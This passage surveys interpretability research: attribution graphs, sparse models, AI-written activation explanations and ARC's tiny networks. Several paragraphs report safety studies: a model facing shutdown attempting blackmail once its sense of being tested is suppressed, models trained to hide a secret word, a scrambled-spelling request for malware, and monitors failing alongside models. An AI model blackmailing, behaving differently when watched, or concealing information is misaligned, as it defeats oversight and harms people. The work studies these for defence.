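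The tools scaled in the sense that they narrowed thousands of nodes to a few dozen. But these nodes mostly carry out the last step. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately did not study how Chinchilla works out which answer is true, which is what most people would want to know.

### Parts that take over when others are removed

Some of the 26 heads in the name-choosing circuit normally do very little but start copying the right name when the regular name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues call them backup name movers. This is an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed part.

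Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and a backup head adds 2, but only when the name mover's contribution is missing. (The numbers are invented.)

| Removed | Score for "Mary" | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | |
| Name mover | 2 | 1 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

Removing the name mover lowers the score by only 1, so a researcher would underestimate its role by two thirds. Removing the backup has no effect, which might suggest that it plays no part in the task. Only removing both reveals the arrangement. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, before counting larger groups.

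Self-repair matters for safety because removing the head that appears to produce a dangerous ability might not remove the ability. A backup that was inactive during the original analysis could still produce it. Self-repair also complicates the standard test of a circuit, since removing everything outside the circuit may change how the parts inside it behave.

One way around the problem is to calculate what a part adds directly to the output, without removing anything. Lieberum and colleagues did this for Chinchilla and compared the results with interventions. The two nodes with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the rest of the model could respond to the change. They suspect that later parts weaken scores that are too strong, and that backup behaviour distorts some of their other results. Direct contributions can also mislead. One head in layer 24 contributed little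 to the output directly but had a large total effect, because it supplies information to the heads that copy the correct letter.

### Tracing one answer through sparse features

Attention heads and whole layers are large parts that often do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a way to build circuits out of features instead. The method produces an *attribution graph*, which shows how features contributed to one token of a model's output on one prompt.

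Anthropic's researchers first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, it has up to 30 million features. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The model with this substitute in place of its neurons is called the *replacement model*.

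The replacement model often gives different answers from the original. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study, by adding "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce and by keeping each head's attention as it was in the original. The corrected version gives the same output as the original, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

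Fixing the attention also makes the arithmetic simple. A feature's contribution to another feature is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. For a given prompt, the total input to the "Austin" feature is the sum of these contributions, with no extra terms for combinations of features.

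A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. The table shows how much can be removed from the graph for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
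| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could probably follow the graph with 27 nodes, but it leaves out over 40% of what the measure counts. Many pruned graphs are much larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because all that mattered was that the word begins with D. They tried to automate this step but found no method that was good enough.

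### How Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

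In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model seems to use both the intermediate step and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

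The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because the graph predicted a particular new answer and the researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method holds part of the model fixed during an intervention, which makes some changes in features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer. The tests also alter whole groups of features at once, often by more than removing them would, so they support the main steps of the explanation but not the thousands of smaller connections.

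### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting further tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

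Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes. The reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7% with the largest set of features. On an unusual prompt, far more of the computation can be missing. When somebody asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. People worried about deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards would especially want to understand prompts like this one.

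The graphs also don't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. When the model was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answered "B" because of a feature active just after the correct option's letter, but not how it identified that option as correct. The name-choosing task would pose the same problem, because its important step is the change in attention from "John" to "Mary". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. Researchers at OpenAI regard this as progress, but say the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many heads.

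A third gap is that a graph shows only active features, but an inactive one may matter more. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Features for well-known people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features, out of tens of millions, are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

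Making the graph shorter can also make it less faithful. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, an ordinary set of transcoders, one per layer, gave a path with seven steps that all involved Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph omits this. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

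Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement model matched the original by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

A graph is also specific to its prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Someone who had explained one of these answers would still have to check how much of the explanation applied to the next. Arithmetic is a partial exception, because researchers can test every sum of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit, 5. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has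 the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

### Training a model to have short circuits

Researchers can also train a new model whose circuits are short from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every grid to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron could then use only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

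The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it, with every other node fixed at its average value. Each node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a single connection point to the list of numbers that the layers share, and each edge is one weight.

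One task is to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the model's first layer of neurons process the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark and detects that there is one. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
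3. The head uses the other neuron as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

A person can follow the circuit for quotation marks and predict what would happen if someone reversed the sign of its second neuron. It has 12 nodes, compared with 26 heads in the name-choosing circuit, but the difference is much larger when counted in weights. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine weights, while the 26 heads contain about five million, because each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000.

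Gao and colleagues also found that deleting only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task. On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence of understanding comes from another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A high average means that one list is inside another. Suppose the output is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a plain list averages 0.1 and a nested one 0.2. But a nested list 40 tokens long averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a plain one. When the researchers tried longer lists, the full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar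 ability. Understanding the circuit therefore let them predict an error they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

These are favourable cases, however. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. The parts of a circuit also have connections that the circuit doesn't use. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. To explain everything these components do, a person would need to understand the other 32 as well.

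*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in a sparse model have explanations individually, in contrast to those of a dense model. A researcher with an explanation for each weight could study a model without choosing a task first, which would help with behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

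Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shortens its circuits but also makes it less capable. Larger models improve on both circuit length and capability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. When leogao (2025), the paper's lead author, announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale. He presumed that a model's high-level goals and principles involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

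### Connecting a readable model to the one people use

One objection to studying sparse models is that they may not explain why a chatbot gave a certain answer, because the chatbot is a different model. A sparse model and a dense one might close quotation marks equally well but use different methods, like the two small networks that detect in different ways whether exactly one input is on.

Gao and colleagues reply that they can train a sparse model to match a particular dense one. They place "bridges" before each layer to translate one model's activations into the other's. During training, they run part of the computation in the dense model and part in the sparse one, and penalise any difference from the dense model's normal predictions. If this works, a part of the sparse model that a person understands corresponds to something identifiable in the dense model.

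The researchers tried the method on a dense model with four layers. In its sparse partner, they found a number that represents the type of quotation mark and changed it from the value for double to the value for single. When they carried this change over to the dense model through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

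These results show that the two models represent some of the same information, and that a bridge can translate between their representations. They don't yet show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because that would require checking the steps between the representation and the answer. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it may leave out information or add errors.

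Researchers would have less work to do if the same circuits recur in many models, because they could learn what to look for from a sparse model without connecting it to another model. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, think efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed if networks trained on similar data did not form similar circuits. It is encouraging that dense models shared the sparse model's mistake with long lists. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and this is only one shared weakness in a simple task.

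Gao and colleagues suggest building bridges for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computation. That would make the problem smaller, but the researchers would have to choose the right examples of deception beforehand.

### Explaining more than one token

All the circuits above explain the choice of a single token. Researchers prefer such tasks partly for convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the name-choosing task three and a half years after the original study, in part because a one-token answer is easy to score. But people usually want an explanation of a paragraph, a program or a decision that followed several pages of written reasoning.

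Lindsey and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". The features at the line break therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

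A plan like this makes a longer output easier to explain, because one fact about the line break partly explains every word that follows. If most long outputs had such plans, a person might understand a page by finding a few of them. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model had no plan in the other poems or their features failed to capture it.

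Without such shortcuts, an answer of 400 tokens would need 400 graphs. At one or two hours each, that is 10 to 20 working weeks, and if only a quarter of the graphs were satisfying, 300 of the tokens would still lack a good explanation. Many of the tokens would be easy or would repeat earlier steps, so the real figure might be lower. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers can produce thousands of words. Anthropic says researchers will need better methods to handle text of that length, and perhaps help from AI systems in making sense of the graphs.

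## Explanations written by AI systems

A dictionary of a million features would take a person years to read, but many copies of an AI system could read it in parallel and write a one-page report on it. Olah wrote in 2023 that interpretability researchers may have to use AI to keep up with it. The report would easily pass two of the four tests for an explanation, because it would have few parts, each with a stated meaning. A reader would still have to check whether it is faithful to the network. A reader who can't do so has to trust the report, which may be useful but doesn't give them an understanding of the network.

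### Labelling neurons and scoring the labels

When Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, they needed a way to mark its work without reading every description. Their procedure had three steps:

1. One model reads passages that activate a neuron strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
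2. A second model receives the description and a passage without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

Suppose the first model describes a neuron as responding to "volcanoes", and the test passage is "Etna and Vesuvius erupted again". (The numbers are invented.)

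| Token | Etna | and | Vesuvius | erupted | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "volcanoes" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 4. The program subtracts 4 from each value, multiplies the two differences for each token, and adds up the products to get 100. It then divides 100 by the square root of 88 × 120, where 88 and 120 are the sums of the squared differences in the two rows. The score is 0.97, so "volcanoes" looks like an excellent description.

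The description "places in Italy" would lead to the same predictions as "volcanoes", and therefore the same score. A sentence such as "Rome lies far from Krakatoa" would distinguish them. If the neuron's activation is 10 at "Rome" and 0 elsewhere, "places in Italy" scores 1, while "volcanoes" scores −0.25 because it leads to a prediction of 10 at "Krakatoa" instead. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged their score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it.

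Even by this generous measure, most of the labels were poor. Only 1.7% of the 307,200 labels captured over half of the variation in activation, which requires a correlation of about 0.7 (0.7 squared is 0.49). A low score doesn't show whether the neuron has no short description, the first model failed to find one, or the second model misapplied a good one.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a sparse autoencoder's feature from the feature's direction alone, without example passages. The trained model can then describe features it was not trained on. This saves a lot of reading, but the description comes without the passages that a person could have used to check it.

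### Turning activations into sentences

An activation verbaliser describes all of a layer's activations at one token in one context, whereas a label describes one neuron or feature across many contexts. The verbaliser's description is closer to what people mean when they ask what a model is thinking. Most early verbalisers learned from questions with known answers. For example, one model reads some instructions, and a second model learns to answer questions about them from the first model's activations. But researchers can train a verbaliser this way only where they already know what the activations contain, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

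A method that Anthropic researchers published in May converts an activation into text and back, instead of relying on known answers. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives the activation in place of an input word and writes a few short paragraphs. A second network, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. It is a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, which is usually about two thirds of the way through. Together, the two networks have roughly 1.7 times as many parameters as the model, and they explain a single layer of it.

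Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text the model has read so far. This typically gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a closer reconstruction, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Guessing what the model has been reading is therefore enough to reach about half of the final score.

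The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cat" whenever the activation represented a dog and "dog" whenever it represented a cat, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be perfect even though every sentence about cats and dogs would be false. The early training on summaries and the penalty for departing from their style make such a code less likely, but neither tests whether the sentences are true.

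Šekrst and Geld write that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes also classified the same activations better than his verbaliser did.

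An intervention is a stronger test because it doesn't rely on the reconstructor alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. The steering worked about half the time. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", though some of the lines were odd.

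This result shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a push towards mice. It is weaker evidence that the original text described a plan correctly, because the push might work whatever the model had been planning. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about another experiment, in which changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text changed the model's choices. The edit may act like an extra instruction in the prompt.

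The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A person could check that finding without steering the model or trusting the verbaliser.

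Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. The texts mention being tested more often when the model reads test transcripts than when it reads real conversations, and less often when researchers make a test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looks.

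Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by hiding a fact in a model and checking whether the verbaliser finds it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and verbalised the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. This is a fairer test than describing the prompt, because the prompt does not contain the secret. But the method requires the original model, which someone investigating a model for hidden information may not have.

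None of these percentages measures how many of the sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the explanations often get the theme right and the details wrong. If a passage mentions a dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. They therefore read for themes, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. This is sensible for forming a hypothesis, but a verbaliser could also repeat the same mistake at neighbouring tokens.

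### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a way to read activations without asking a second model to write anything. It starts from a question about cause and effect. If an activation changed slightly, which words would the model become more likely to say, either now or later in the text? The researchers calculated this for 1,000 prompts and averaged the results:

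J = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

word scores = W × normalised(J × activations)

J is a grid of numbers, with a separate grid for each layer, and is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for this kind of grid. W is the grid of weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The averaging matters because an activation can affect a word in ways specific to one prompt. If a small change to the activation raises the score of "lemon" by 4 in one prompt and lowers it by 4 in another, the average is 0. If it raises the score by 2 in both, the average is 2, and the direction of that change is a good candidate for the model's general way of preparing to output "lemon".

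The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be produced by adding a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, and the rest lies outside the J-space. The lens detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word.

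The J-space's share of the variance doesn't measure how much it affects the model's answers, however. When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

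Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance, and the part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the inside part for that of another item, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part with equal force.

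Much of what a language model does happens outside the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model's answer to a question about the passage's language became French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across most of the middle layers, left the model's scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions almost unchanged, while its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero.

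In one safety experiment, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Because the removal changed what the model did, the result is informative even to readers who doubt accounts of the model's thoughts.

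But a list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related, so the reader has to infer it, and some lists make no sense to anyone. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases instead. To check that the scores come from the model's state, it keeps the candidate phrases fixed and swaps in the state from another text, which should change their ranking.

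Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, whom Anthropic invited to comment, observe in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that 25 concepts is well above the usual estimate of three or four for human working memory, but that many of the words are facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the middle layers. A person could follow that many at one token. But 25 words at each of 400 tokens make 10,000 words for a single layer, so an investigator examining many conversations would soon want an AI system to read the lists.

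Nanda, who contributed to the same commentary, repeated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model, because if training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become as automatic for the model as writing Spanish.

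### A proof that people can check only in part

Olah compares interpretability done by AI to the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing all maps to nearly 2,000 cases and having a computer check them. People can study the reduction and read the program, but nobody can grasp the whole proof. Many mathematicians find such a proof ugly. Olah feels similarly about automated interpretability, but he worries more about whether people should trust one AI system to audit another.

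The computer proof is easier to trust than a verbaliser's report because people wrote the program, every case had a definite answer, and others could repeat the work with their own programs. A verbaliser is itself a neural network that nobody can explain, and people don't agree on what would settle whether a model "believes" that its user is Russian. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results in which the verbaliser's texts draw on its own processing rather than that of the model it describes.

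The verbaliser may also share the model's faults, especially if it began as a copy of the model. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and a verbaliser that examines their activations also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous models pass both checks. If the verbaliser fails on exactly the models that behave well in tests, 10% still pass, and the second check only makes people more confident without catching any more dangerous models. Olah expects that many ways of making an AI auditor trustworthy would correlate its failures with those of other safety methods. Building the verbaliser from an unrelated model would reduce the risk, although models trained on similar text may still share some faults.

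A report can also be true but omit what matters most. If an AI system describes a million features in 100 sentences, each sentence covers 10,000 features on average. A sentence could be right about 9,999 of them and omit one that is active when the model hides a mistake. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who has heard that these tools reveal a model's true thoughts would take a report that mentions no problem as proof that there is none.

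Defenders of AI-written explanations can answer much of this by testing the explanations instead of trusting the AI that wrote them. Checking a label's predictions can show that it is wrong, if the test includes cases like Krakatoa, where rival labels lead to different predictions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a similar idea for whole activations. One model turns the activation into text, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone, so it can't fill gaps from the activation or the original passage. Interventions go further, because they test the explanation against the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld regard them as the best standard available, but doubt that researchers have the resources to run them for every explanation of a model that people use billions of times a day.

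Olah suggests a middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. People explained the answers in Russian in roughly this way, using the verbaliser to generate a possible cause and then finding it in the training data. This approach works well for explaining something a model has already done, because people can use the behaviour to work out where to look.

Checking a sample of labels works less well for showing that a model will *never* do something. A person who checks 300 labels chosen at random from a million, and finds them all correct, can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That still allows almost 10,000 wrong labels, whereas a single bad case would invalidate the proof of the four colour theorem. The person could check the most important labels instead, but with a million to choose from, they would probably have to ask the AI system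 which ones those are.

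## Complete understanding tested on very small networks

Nobody can check every label in a dictionary of a million features, but a person might still hope to understand a very small network completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to verify the safety of AI systems, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced them, appeared during a debate over whether complete understanding is a sensible goal. It reports that the largest network ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, few enough for a person to read in about seven minutes, but failed.

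### What would count as full understanding

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights. Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. Sampling can show that a network is right 95% of the time without explaining why.

An example adapted from ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how ARC's kind of estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a network has ten inputs that can each be on or off, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests an average output of 0. Somebody runs 100 of the 1,024 possible combinations and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling gives an average of 1. ARC's kind of estimate gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it keeps the original guess of 0 for the 924 untested combinations until somebody finds a reason in the weights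 to change it. ARC takes this approach because it is worried about models that behave well on every input people try but dangerously on one they haven't tried.

Knowing a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^−18, so plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure the probability of each separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

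ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because each run takes little computation. The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3%, and running it once takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs would typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, and a laptop could do them in well under a second. A method might estimate one network's accuracy correctly by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

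ARC's stricter measure is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. A fair coin landing on heads carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. The total is the surprise of every coincidence the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains once a person has the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, the 256 outputs would have 256 bits of surprise.

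| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row is a complete explanation, because the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and an OR of two opposites is always TRUE. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates at first reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final step, which saves 84 bits, depends on it. A person who kept only discoveries with an immediate benefit would have discarded the pattern.

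ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find it. ARC doesn't ask for a proof, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between a network's parts, even incidental ones, so short proofs about networks tend to give weak guarantees. It compares understanding without proof to expecting a tenth of the digits of π to be 0. Nobody has proved this, but people expect it because they know of no pattern that would favour any digit.

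### Ten parameters

The smallest network ARC describes in detail takes two numbers and has to identify the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. The network is recurrent, so it processes one number at a time and carries its activations over to the next step. It has two hidden neurons and no biases. Two weights connect the input to the hidden neurons, four connect these neurons to themselves and each other, and four connect the neurons to the two outputs.

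ARC built one version by hand, and it gives the right answer every time. The input has a weight of 1 to the first neuron and −1 to the second. Each neuron has a weight of −1 to itself and 1 to the other. If the numbers are 3 and then 1, the sums at the first step are 3 and −3, and the negative sum becomes 0, so the activations are 3 and 0. At the second step, the first neuron computes −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and the second computes 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The second neuron now holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, and it raises the score for the answer "second number". If the second number were larger, the first neuron would hold the difference instead.

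The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. ARC first rescales its neurons so that the input weights become 1 and −1, which doesn't affect the outputs. Each neuron's weight to itself then lies between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other is at least 1. From these facts ARC proves that the score for "second number" minus the score for "first number" always has the form

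difference = a × first number − b × second number

where a and b are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active at each step. If the two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane, straight lines from the origin divide the plane into six regions, each with its own a and b.

In four of the regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. The other two regions contain the line where the two inputs are equal, and there the network is reliable only if a and b are almost equal. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 2.001 and b is 2. For the inputs 1 and 1.0003, the difference is (2.001 × 1) − (2 × 1.0003) = 0.0004. Because this is positive, the network wrongly identifies the second input as the smaller one.

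In the trained network, a and b agree to about 1 part in 2,048 in both of these regions. The mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line of equal numbers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle has 2π radians, and the random test pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

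| Check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
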